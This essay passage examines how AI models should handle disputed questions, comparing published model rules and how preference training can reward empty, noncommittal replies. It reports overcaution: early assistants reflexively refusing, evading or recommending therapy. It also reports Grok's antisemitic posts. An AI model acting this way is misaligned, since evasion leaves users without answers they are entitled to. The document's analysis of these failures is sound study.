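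In a later study outside the laboratory, *Checking facts and fighting back*, Pingree, Watson and colleagues (2018) paid 1,187 American adults to get their news from a purpose-built website for five days in June 2017. They randomly varied whether the site carried fact checks and whether it carried opinion pieces defending journalism. Fact checks raised trust in the media, confidence in finding the truth and willingness to use a similar site again, but only for people whose site also carried the opinion pieces. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded alike. The effects were small, but participants clicked on few fact checks, about one for every two people.

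The opinion pieces may have helped because readers who already suspect bias need a reason to believe a fact check is honest. If so, it might help for an assistant to show how it reached a verdict, for example by naming the studies it used. This is a guess, because the researchers tested a defence of the profession, not an explanation of how a verdict was reached.

### Five steps for drafting

These results, together with the research on dilution, suggest an order for writing the answer:

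1. Give the supported answer first.
2. Say how strong the support is, and what it consists of.
3. Give opposing points the room their strength earns.
4. Name the choice that depends on the user's values.
5. Stop, unless the user asks for more.

The experiments give clearer support for including the answer than for putting it first. The statement worked both at the top of Dunwoody's story and after the contrarian view in Imundo and Rapp's. The argument for putting it in the first sentence is mainly practical, since some people read no further.

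Some ways of expressing uncertainty in the second step are better than others. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Expressing uncertainty as a range or a probability had either a positive effect on belief and credibility or none. Portraying experts as disagreeing never had a positive effect, and most of the negative results came from experiments of this kind. So if an estimate is imprecise but nobody disputes the method, an assistant should give the range and not write that "experts differ". If experts do disagree, as they do over deterrence, the assistant has to say so. Users will end up less confident, but the disagreement justifies that.

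The third step is to judge objections by their quality. An objection that could change the answer deserves a sentence or two and a reply, while the rest may be left out. It is easy to overrate an objection because many people signed it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

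The user needs to know what the choice depends on, so "Ultimately, it's up to you" does not complete the fourth step. On some questions there is hardly any choice to name. Whether the MMR vaccine causes autism does not depend on anyone's values, and adding a line about personal choice would suggest that it did.

On an open question, the supported answer is that the evidence doesn't decide it, and most of the reply goes to the fourth step. An assistant might answer the death penalty question like this:

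> Evidence can't settle that by itself. Research hasn't shown whether executions deter murder, and American courts have sentenced innocent people to death. Your answer also depends on whether you think any crime deserves death, and what risk of killing an innocent person you would accept. I can give you the best case for either side.

### The savings question in full

A worker thinking of putting their retirement savings into their employer's shares needs to know that most individual shares do badly, even though the market as a whole has done very well. In "Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?" (2018), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder compared about 26,000 American shares with one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the US government. Four out of seven shares returned less than Treasury bills over their time on the market between 1926 and 2016. The best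 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain, and the rest together only matched Treasury bills. His later figures cover 29,078 shares up to the end of 2023, and 51.6% of them lost money over their lifetimes.

A market can rise while most of its shares fall. Suppose someone puts £100 into each of ten companies. Years later, six of the holdings are worth £50 each, three are worth £200 each and one is worth £2,000. Their £1,000 has become £2,900, but someone who had picked one company at random would have had a 60% chance of losing half their money.

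Bessembinder's figures count small, short-lived companies equally with large ones, so they exaggerate the risk for someone who works for a big, established company. They also leave out the fact that the worker's wages come from the same company as the shares. At the end of 2000, Enron's employees had roughly 60% of the money in their company retirement plan in Enron shares, some of which they could not sell before age 50. The company went bankrupt in December 2001, when the shares were nearly worthless, and dismissed about 4,000 people almost at once.

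American law treats this as a serious risk. Since 1974 it has generally barred traditional pension funds, in which the employer promises a set income, from holding more than 10% of their assets in the employer's own shares. The limit does not cover most plans in which workers choose their own investments, even though those workers are the least likely to know about the danger.

Some details favour the shares. If an employer sells them at a 15% discount, a worker pays £85 for something worth £100 and would make almost 18% before tax and fees by selling immediately. Some employers also pay their own contributions in shares, and a worker who refused those would give up pay. Neither the discount nor the contributions are a reason to leave everything in the shares afterwards.

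An assistant could turn all this into at least four kinds of answer. A falsely balanced one:

> There are good arguments both ways. Your employer's shares let you invest in a business you know, possibly at a discount. A broad fund spreads your money more widely. Some people prefer one and some the other.

An evasive one:

> Saving for retirement is a very personal decision. It's important to think about your goals, your time horizon and how you feel about risk. A financial adviser can help you find the right approach.

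A restrained but informative one:

> I wouldn't keep all of it in your company's shares if you'll need the money to live on. If the company failed, you could lose your job and your savings together, and most individual shares have done worse than very safe government debt. A fund holding hundreds of companies removes most of that risk. Discounted shares can still be worth buying if you're free to sell them soon. How much you keep in the company after that depends on how much you could afford to lose.

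And full advocacy:

> Please don't do this. Enron's staff believed in their company too, and thousands of them lost everything. Imagine explaining that to your children. There is no good argument for buying your employer's shares. Move your money into an index fund today, and tell me when it's done.

| Answer | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely balanced | Low | Describes both options but hides how unequal the risks are |
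| Evasive | Low | Gives no assessment |
| Restrained but informative | Low: a recommendation with its reasons, made once | Gives the direction, the strength, the exception and the remaining choice |
| Full advocacy | High: fear, guilt, an order and a demand to report back | Right about the danger, but overstates the losses and denies the case for discounted shares |

The first three answers put about equal pressure on the user, so a developer can't justify the first two on grounds of restraint. The advocate's answer is much more forceful than the restrained one but less informative. People who argue hard tend to leave out whatever weakens their case, and this answer left out the discount, which might have been worth a significant amount of money to the worker.

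### What genetic counsellors learned about withholding advice

For decades, genetic counsellors, who help people understand inherited conditions and tests for them, tried to explain the risks and options without recommending a choice. They called this approach non-directive. When the geneticist Sheldon Reed named the profession in 1947, geneticists had good reason to avoid telling people whether to have children. American states had forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people in the name of eugenics, and Nazi Germany had gone much further. Counsellors also drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that therapists should help clients find their own answers.

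The approach suited the decisions counsellors mostly dealt with, such as whether to have a prenatal test or continue a pregnancy. Couples with the same facts choose differently because they differ about disability, abortion and what they can cope with. A recommendation would have replaced the couple's values with the counsellor's.

Critics doubted that anyone could practise nondirective genetic counselling. In 1991 the British geneticist Angus Clarke argued that offering a prenatal test implies that it would be reasonable to act on the result. In a 1997 study of 131 consultation transcripts, Susan Michie and colleagues found an average of nearly six statements of advice per consultation. The psychologist Seymour Kessler complained that counsellors had come to define nondirectiveness by what they must not do. He wanted it to mean actively helping clients to think and decide for themselves,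 and he reserved "directive" for attempts to undermine their freedom by pressure or deception.

The growth of cancer genetics made it harder to defend withholding recommendations from patients. Women with a harmful change in the BRCA1 gene have a high risk of ovarian cancer, and medical guidelines generally recommend removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes between 35 and 40, once a woman has finished having children. A counsellor who explained the risk but not the recommendation would leave out something most patients want to know. In 2006 the American professional society for genetic counsellors adopted a definition of genetic counselling that includes promoting informed choices and doesn't mention non-directiveness. Many counsellors now pass on well-supported recommendations but still decline to advise on whether to continue a pregnancy.

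This is close to the distinction between force and content. Counsellors had a good reason not to push clients, but they took it too far and withheld useful information, then partly corrected themselves. But a counsellor may have an hour with the client and can see when they are upset or have misunderstood, while an assistant may have only a line of text to go on.

### When the user has a plan and has not asked

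Suppose the worker writes, "Draft an email to HR asking to move my whole pension into company shares," and never asks whether the plan is wise. The assistant could write the email without comment, write it and mention the risk, or raise the risk before writing it.

In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a similar silence in medicine. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was expecting a large baby, faced a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She had told her doctor she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked about that specific risk. The doctor did not mention it, partly because she thought women who knew would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. The court sided with Montgomery. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any risk that a reasonable person in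 the patient's position would consider significant, unless the patient doesn't want to know.

People can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, which is the best argument for mentioning it. The worker may think the employer is the safest company because it is the one they understand. If, to use invented numbers, one in five people making this request doesn't know about the risk, and one in three of those would change the plan on hearing of it, then a warning helps one user in fifteen. The other fourteen read a sentence they didn't need. A ruined retirement is so much worse than an unneeded sentence that the warning would be worthwhile even if it helped far fewer people.

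There are also good reasons for an assistant to stay silent. The user may have thought the plan through, or have a large pension elsewhere that they saw no need to mention. Unrequested advice can be condescending, and if an assistant comments on every plan, people learn to skip its comments, including the important ones. An assistant also has much less information about the user's life than Montgomery's doctor had about her pregnancy, and it has no comparable duty of care.

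So the assistant should probably volunteer an assessment when the possible harm is serious or hard to undo, the evidence is strong, and nothing suggests that the user already knows the risk. In the pension example, it would draft the email as asked and add a sentence or two about the risk of losing job and savings together. If the worker replies that they know and want to go ahead, the assistant should drop the subject. If the assistant is about to take an irreversible action itself, it has to give the warning first.

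None of this applies when the user's plan only reflects values the assistant might question. Someone who wants help with a speech for abolishing the death penalty hasn't asked for the case against abolition, so the assistant should help them write a good speech. If the draft claims that studies have proved executions don't deter murder, the assistant should point out that studies haven't proved this, because an opponent could easily expose the mistake.

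### Whether any verdict steers the user

Some people object that an assistant steers users whenever it gives a verdict, however mildly worded, because users trust it and a "no" from a trusted source changes minds. The pie chart in van der Linden's experiment changed some people's minds without any argument.

Leaving the verdict out also changes minds. Readers of falsely balanced articles became less certain that vaccines are safe, and the evasive answer on savings leaves the worker at greater risk than a warning would. An assistant that has to reply can't avoid all influence, but it can leave users able to disagree by giving reasons they can check and stating how sure it is.

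An answer can also state the goal that its recommendation depends on. If the answer is "Not all of it, if you'll need the money to live on", a worker with other savings can see that the advice may not apply to them. Montgomery's doctor, by contrast, in effect decided which birth was best and then withheld the fact that might have led her patient to disagree.

The objection is much stronger against verdicts on open questions. If an assistant told everyone who asked that the death penalty should be abolished, its reasons would include a view about what murderers deserve, which users can't check the way they can check a study. So in the fourth step, the assistant names the choice and leaves it to the user.

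### Whether users will stop thinking

The other common objection is that users will take the verdict and skip the reasons, and there is good evidence that they do. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 on an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants often followed its bad suggestions, even when these came with explanations. They did so less when they had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it, but they also liked those versions less.

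Gajos and Lena Mamykina studied learning in three similar experiments, published in 2022. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but learned nothing about nutrition. The same was true of people who chose first and saw the recommendation afterwards. People who saw only the explanation and had to draw their own conclusion made better choices and also learned about nutrition.

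Making people commit to a judgment first can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional judgment before seeing the tool's findings were less likely to agree with them, whether or not the findings were correct.

None of these experiments tested the simplest change, putting the reasons before the verdict in the same message. This may have little effect, since a reader in a hurry can skip to the last line. The gain in learning came from leaving the recommendation out entirely, and the harm from omitting it can outweigh that gain. A parent deciding whether to keep tomorrow's vaccination appointment needs the answer much more than practice in reading medical studies, and might draw the wrong conclusion without it.

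When users do want to understand something, the assistant can ask for their thinking before giving its own. It could ask a student writing about deterrence what they make of the main studies, and give its assessment only after they reply. It could ask the worker to estimate how much of their savings would be left if the company failed, and then comment on the plan. Users should be able to decline and get the verdict straight away, because someone who asks a plain question twice and gets another exercise has received an evasive non-answer.

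## Wording the rule: what developers and governments have told assistants to do

Several AI developers have published the rules they want their assistants to follow on disputed subjects. One way to compare the rules is to imagine what a model that followed each one to the letter would tell a parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. No real model follows a rule that literally, because it learns from much more than the rule. But a rater who scores thousands of answers against a rule may apply it fairly literally, and the model learns from those scores.

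### "Don't try to change anyone's mind"

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was the first draft of a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI planned to use it as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who prepare material for preference training. Under one default rule, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", the assistant should "aim to inform, not influence". If presenting facts conflicted with this aim, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that users can believe whatever they want.

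OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrated the rule with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. When the user first mentions this, the ideal reply is that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, followed by "Why do you ask?" When the user insists that it is flat, the ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In OpenAI's example of a bad reply, the assistant apologises, declines to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception that goes against well-established evidence. That reply is stiff and rather preachy, but it mentions evidence, which the ideal reply to the same message does not.

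If a parent asked whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, a model that followed its instructions literally would first report the scientific consensus that it does not. If the parent replied, "No, it does cause autism", the model would say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. People usually say this about religion or taste, so the parent could reasonably infer that the link is a matter of opinion too. The model would also give them no reason to reconsider the false belief they had just stated.

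The draft treated a clash between the facts and the rule as an "extreme" case. But the two clash whenever someone asks about a false belief they hold, because an accurate answer is quite likely to change their mind.

Critics objected to the rule at once. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book*, Luiza Jarovsky, who runs the AI training company Implement Privacy, called it a slippery slope for dangerous misinformation. OpenAI specifically asked for feedback on the rule because it wasn't sure how far a model should be responsible for not reinforcing misinformation, or how anyone should determine what is factual.

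The same draft contained a much better rule. On topics with several viewpoints, the assistant was to "clearly explain the level of support for each view" and give better-supported views more attention. This is close to requiring a weight-of-evidence statement, and a model that followed it would tell the parent that nearly all the research supports one view. OpenAI's draft therefore required the right answer, even though another of its rules discouraged the model from defending that answer. For cases where information alone might influence someone, the draft compared the assistant to a talented, honest employee advising a manager. Such an employee would presumably tell the manager that a belief was false, explain why, and leave the decision to them.

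### "Don't have an agenda"

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) replaced the rule. A new chapter called "Seek the truth together" tells the assistant never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering can include manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

| | May 2024 | February 2025 |
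|---|---|---|
| Main rule | "Don't try to change anyone's mind" | "Don't have an agenda" |
| Reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat | "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" | "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" |
| Questions with one defensible answer | Explain how much support each view has | Answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications" |
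| Avoiding a controversial topic | No specific rule | A form of steering |

The new flat-Earth reply is only slightly different, but it no longer treats the shape of the Earth as a matter of opinion. OpenAI explains that this user didn't seem interested in the facts, so the assistant keeps to its position without trying to persuade them. In another version of the conversation, the user says the horizon looks flat. The assistant agrees that it does, explains that the Earth is too large for the curve to show from the ground, and points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. Similarly, if a parent says their son's symptoms began soon after his vaccination, the assistant should acknowledge the timing and explain why the two often coincide.

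OpenAI also included a good example of an evasive non-answer. When a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, one bad reply is a refusal. Another describes the square's cultural importance, the founding of the People's Republic there in 1949 and the large gatherings since, but omits the 1989 massacre. OpenAI notes that this second reply "evades the point of the question", though a rater who checked each sentence for accuracy might well have passed it.

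Persuasion is allowed if the user asks for it. When someone writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should make the case for taxes. It breaks the rules if it replies that it isn't there to convince anyone. This seems right, because a user who has asked for an argument knows what they are getting.

Both the 2024 and 2025 documents rank answers by confidence and correctness, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. On the vaccine question, a plain "no" ranks first and "probably not, though nobody can rule it out" ranks second. "Researchers disagree, so there may be a link" ranks below declining to answer. A rater using this scale would rightly mark false balance more harshly than refusal. But the rater might count an evasive non-answer as "no answer" and give it the same mark as an open refusal, although it is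 more likely to mislead.

### What the newer wording leaves unclear

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) keeps most of this but has some gaps. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But the belief that the MMR vaccine is linked to autism has many more supporters than the evidence justifies. A model that applies the rule literally might give the belief a paragraph because so many people hold it. OpenAI could fix this by specifying acceptance among people who know the evidence.

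It had also added a sentence to the February text, under which the assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support but should not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". Condemning people rarely helps, but "persuade" is ambiguous. It could mean pressing someone or giving them reasons, and the assistant does give reasons in the example about the horizon. This brings back a little of the 2024 problem, because a rater who read the sentence without the example might mark down a patient explanation of the MMR studies.

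OpenAI gives its assistant different rules for different types of questions. The assistant should give the best-supported answer to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The death penalty would fall under the moral rule, which suits the question of what murderers deserve. But a model that treated the whole subject as moral might report that supporters believe executions deter murder and opponents believe they don't, without mentioning that the research is inconclusive. The rules include no instructions for handling a question that is partly factual and partly moral.

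One of OpenAI's examples has this weakness. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, and in the approved reply the assistant says that such taxes can raise significant revenue, and that opponents suggest they could discourage investment and slow growth. It doesn't say how large either effect is or how good the evidence is. Models and raters probably learn at least as much from an example as from the rule above it, and this one teaches them to present both sides without weighing them.

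OpenAI gives a better example for the savings question. On legal, medical and financial matters, the assistant should inform people without giving the definitive advice that a licensed professional would give. A model that applied this rule literally could easily end up not answering. To prevent that, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The bad reply says that the assistant isn't a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on goals, timeline and risk tolerance. The good reply also declines to give direct advice and suggests a professional, but it still answers the user by adding that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual shares. A worker asking about their employer's shares would still need the specific warning about their job.

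Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override many of these rules. In one approved example, the assistant answers as an opponent of affirmative action because a developer told it to, although the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that objectivity and truthfulness are defaults which only explicit instructions can change. The company also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. So the rule protects a parent using ChatGPT better than one using another company's app, even if both run on the same model.

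OpenAI has kept revising the document, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The flat-Earth user's opening message contained such a premise, as does the question "Why does the MMR vaccine cause autism?"

### Anthropic's traits and constitution

In a November 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic listed character traits that it trains Claude to have. One describes the model's role as "to inform, not to guide", nearly the same phrase OpenAI used in 2024. This trait does no harm on the vaccine question if the model counts the state of the evidence as information. It would work badly on the savings question, because the worker wants guidance. The post is about politics, but a model might apply the trait more widely.

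Another trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This aim is reasonable on the death penalty but risky on vaccines. Once prominent politicians on one side start to doubt a vaccine, a plain answer about it can sound partisan even though the evidence hasn't changed. A model that followed the rule literally would then soften its answer to avoid sounding partisan. An assistant can't control which facts people associate with a party, so it is safer to aim for fair treatment of both sides than for answers that reveal no political leaning.

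Anthropic published Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. A model that followed only this clause might tell the parent that there are several perspectives on MMR. But Claude must also never create a false impression, whether by technically true statements, misleading implicature or "selective emphasis", which rules out that two-sided answer. The constitution also rules out evasive answers, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

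The constitution resolves much of the tension in a passage on even-handedness, which compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Claude should be reticent mainly on questions, such as the ethics of abortion, where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the roundness of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Askell and Carlsmith add that "none of this licenses false balance". This is the closest of the published rules to the epistemic criterion, and a model that followed it literally would tell the parent no.

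If a user asks for Claude's own view of the death penalty, Claude may politely decline while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's approved replies to a question about affirmative action include "I don't have any opinions on that". That reply is simpler, but it may not be quite true of a model whose answers lean one way when researchers test it. Acknowledging a view but withholding it is more candid, though some users may wonder what the view is and whether it has affected the rest of the answer.

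The constitution leaves a good deal to Claude's judgment. Words such as "generally" and "mainly" allow exceptions without listing them, and Claude has to decide who counts as informed and when evidence is clear. A model that wrongly thought the MMR evidence was ambiguous could follow the passage and still give a falsely balanced answer. The constitution also gives little guidance on questions where the evidence favors one side but isn't conclusive, such as the origin of COVID-19 in early 2020. The savings question is easier, because Claude should volunteer information that it reasonably concludes the user would want. A worker who asks only for an email to HR would probably want to know about the risk.

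### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's safety guidelines for Gemini prohibit inaccurate statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, including medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. If a user asked whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, the reply "Researchers disagree about MMR and autism" would break this rule. But a model could follow the rule literally and still evade the question by replying "Autism is a complex condition," which is accurate. A ban on false statements therefore needs a second rule that the assistant must answer what the user asked.

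When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue without favouring some views over others. This was an aim rather than a full set of rules, but it made no exception for questions with a clear answer. Whether vaccines cause autism is contentious, so a model that followed the statement literally would give the parent both sides.

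Meta also suggested a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) for Llama 4. In it, Meta told the model not to refuse political questions and to avoid phrases that imply moral superiority or authority, such as "it's important to". Banning such phrases probably makes answers less preachy, but it doesn't affect whether they contain an assessment, since an assistant can warn the worker about their employer's shares, or fail to, without using those phrases.

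xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began publishing its system prompts in May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. By early July, the prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and to look for sources representing all parties to a dispute. On the vaccine question these instructions conflict. The demand for substantiation leads to a plain "no", while the search for all parties would bring in anti-vaccine groups whatever the quality of their evidence.

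On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims. The company later put most of the blame on older instructions that had been reactivated by mistake, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Telling a model to be bold does not help it work out what is true, and the model may treat giving offence as the aim. Developers who are tired of evasive answers may still be tempted to write similar instructions.

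That month, users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a disputed question. xAI responded with an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This ban on an agenda is unusually specific because it names the sources whose views might influence the model's answers. Anyone who can see the model's searches can check whether it followed the instruction.

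### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, though a developer may not want to train separate models for the public. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles.

Under the principle of truth-seeking, models should be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. They should put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models should be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the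 user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures, as Gemini had done. In another, a model told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's February 2025 rules had included almost the same question, whether misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case, and gave "Yes" as the right answer.

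Applied literally, truth-seeking means giving a plain "no" to the parent who asks whether MMR causes autism. Neutrality doesn't change that answer, because the studies' findings are not ideological judgments. The two principles are compatible on paper, but they can conflict when someone has to decide what counts as ideology. Under the order, the government decides, and it is itself a party to some of the disputes. The CDC has dropped its statement that vaccines do not cause autism, so an official could conceivably see a model's firm "no" as taking sides against the agency.

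The order's definition of DEI makes a conflict more likely on race and sex, because it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among the things a model should not promote. Suppose an official asks whether American employers discriminate against Black applicants. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, and those with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a response. A truthful answer would report this result. A supplier might worry that it sounded like one of the dogmas on the list, and train the model to say that opinions differ.

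Suppliers have reason to be nervous, because the order makes them liable for the cost of shutting down a system if an agency ends the contract over a breach. A clear answer is more likely than a vague one to trigger a complaint about ideology. The truth-seeking principle should discourage vagueness, but a breach would be hard to prove because an evasive non-answer contains nothing false.

The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must write the two principles into contracts. The guidance relies mostly on disclosure. Suppliers have to provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works and its limits, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests,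 but they don't have to demand the model's weights. Disclosure is a sensible approach because officials can read a system prompt and see whether it contains a slant. It is less useful against evasion, which can come from training without anyone writing it down.

Other governments have written different kinds of rules. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A plain answer to the parent would clearly not break it. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer would have good reason to have its assistant give the evasive reply about Tiananmen Square that OpenAI warns against.

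### Choices for whoever writes the rule

A rule-writer has to decide whether to forbid persuasion or only the pursuit of an agenda. A ban on persuasion is easier to apply, because a rater can see when an answer argues for something but can't observe a model's motives. However, it penalises good explanations as well as pressure, while a ban on agendas allows the explanations. OpenAI partly solved this by listing signs of an agenda, such as hidden facts and selective emphasis. Listing signs of pressure, such as repetition, would also help, because a rater can check for these without penalising the assistant for giving a verdict.

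The rule-writer also has to decide whether to require balance always or only on open questions. If the rule always requires balance, the parent gets the wrong answer every time, although nobody has to judge which questions are open and the developer can tell any critic that it treats all views alike. If the rule covers only open questions, the model will sometimes misclassify a question, and the developer will have to defend its classifications in public. Misclassifications are easier to accept because they affect only some answers and the developer can correct them.

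The examples given with a rule matter a lot. OpenAI says its examples often involve hard prompts close to an important boundary, and some do. But its example of false neutrality is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a question hardly anyone would get wrong. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use the roundness of the Earth, which is not much harder. Better examples would be a vaccine question asked after a health agency has changed its position for political reasons, a financial plan that is risky for almost everyone, and a moral question that contains a factual claim.

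Developers disagree most about whether to write rules or explain principles. OpenAI argues for explicit rules because they give the public something definite to criticise, help people tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or a policy, and make models more predictable. It also argues that a more intelligent model would still need rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

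Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on judgment. Its constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. An assistant that learned this would probably give many evasive non-answers.

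Each company uses both rules and explained principles. OpenAI gives reasons for many of its rules and accepts that rules can't capture everything that matters, while Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do. For disputed questions, a mixture seems best. Rules suit what a rater can see, such as whether the assistant answered, but deciding whether a question is open needs an explained principle. A rule to follow the CDC on vaccines would have failed in November 2025, whereas a model that had learned why the agency deserved trust could have detected that the reason no longer applied.

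A short rule along these lines might read:

> When someone asks which answer is right, give the one the evidence supports and say how strong the evidence is. If informed people disagree because the evidence is mixed or their values differ, explain which it is and describe the main positions fairly. Give your reasons, but don't repeat them, play on people's fears or bring the subject up again uninvited. If you won't answer, say so.

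An assistant that followed this rule literally would tell the parent "no" with reasons, and explain further if the parent raised a particular doubt. It would tell the worker once that putting everything into one company is a serious risk. It would tell someone asking about the death penalty that the research on deterrence is inconclusive and that the rest depends on their values. The rule would not help a model that misjudged the evidence. It also does not cover the worker who asks only for an email to HR, so it would need another sentence about volunteering a warning when the harm is serious and the user may not know about it.

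## Training restraint without rewarding non-answers

A developer can write a good rule requiring plain answers and still train the assistant to break it if the people who rate its replies prefer noncommittal ones.

### How an empty reply can win

In preference training, a model learns to produce answers that human or AI raters score higher. Anthropic's researchers describe a typical version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022):

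1. People read pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose between them.
2. A second model, called a preference model, learns from those choices to give the better reply in each pair a higher score.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

The scores predict what raters would choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then:

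P(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose raters compare plain answers to a touchy question with an empty reply, such as "This is a sensitive subject and people hold many views." The empty reply's score is set at zero.

| Reply | Raters' choices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | | 0 |
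| Plain, and raters find it acceptable | 60% prefer it to the empty reply | +0.41 |
| Plain, and raters find it wrong or offensive | 5% prefer it to the empty reply | −2.94 |

If the model can't predict how raters will take a plain answer, and one in five goes down badly, its expected score is:

0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 2.94 ≈ −0.26

The empty reply does better, even though most raters would choose an acceptable plain answer over it. With these numbers, plain answers do better only when the chance of a bad reception is below about 12%.

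That chance depends on the raters as well as the truth. A model is right to answer that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, but if one rater in five believes in a link or finds a flat "no" cold, the calculation gives the same result. "Researchers disagree" could score better still, because a rater who doesn't know the research may think it informative and fair.

Reinforcement learning can also exaggerate a slight preference among raters. Because it trains the model to maximise its score, the model may end up giving the favoured kind of reply nearly every time, even if only 60% of raters preferred it. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but in Anthropic's 2022 work this penalty was so small that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

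### Anthropic's early assistants

Early in that work, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model could probably earn a very good score on a harmful request by replying "I can't answer that." It only had to learn to recognise such requests, which is much easier than learning to be helpful.

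The way the researchers collected ratings made this worse. To expose the model's weaknesses, they asked people to provoke it into harmful replies and pick the more harmful of each pair. The models learned from this data what to avoid, but saw no examples of a very good response, such as explaining to the user why a request was harmful. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future.

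Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the earlier assistant's evasiveness to what raters had rewarded. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Many of the replies the paper calls evasive were open refusals.

Their new method replaced human ratings of harmlessness with an AI model's ratings. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of replies, using one of 16 principles each time. The researchers trained the preference model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections.

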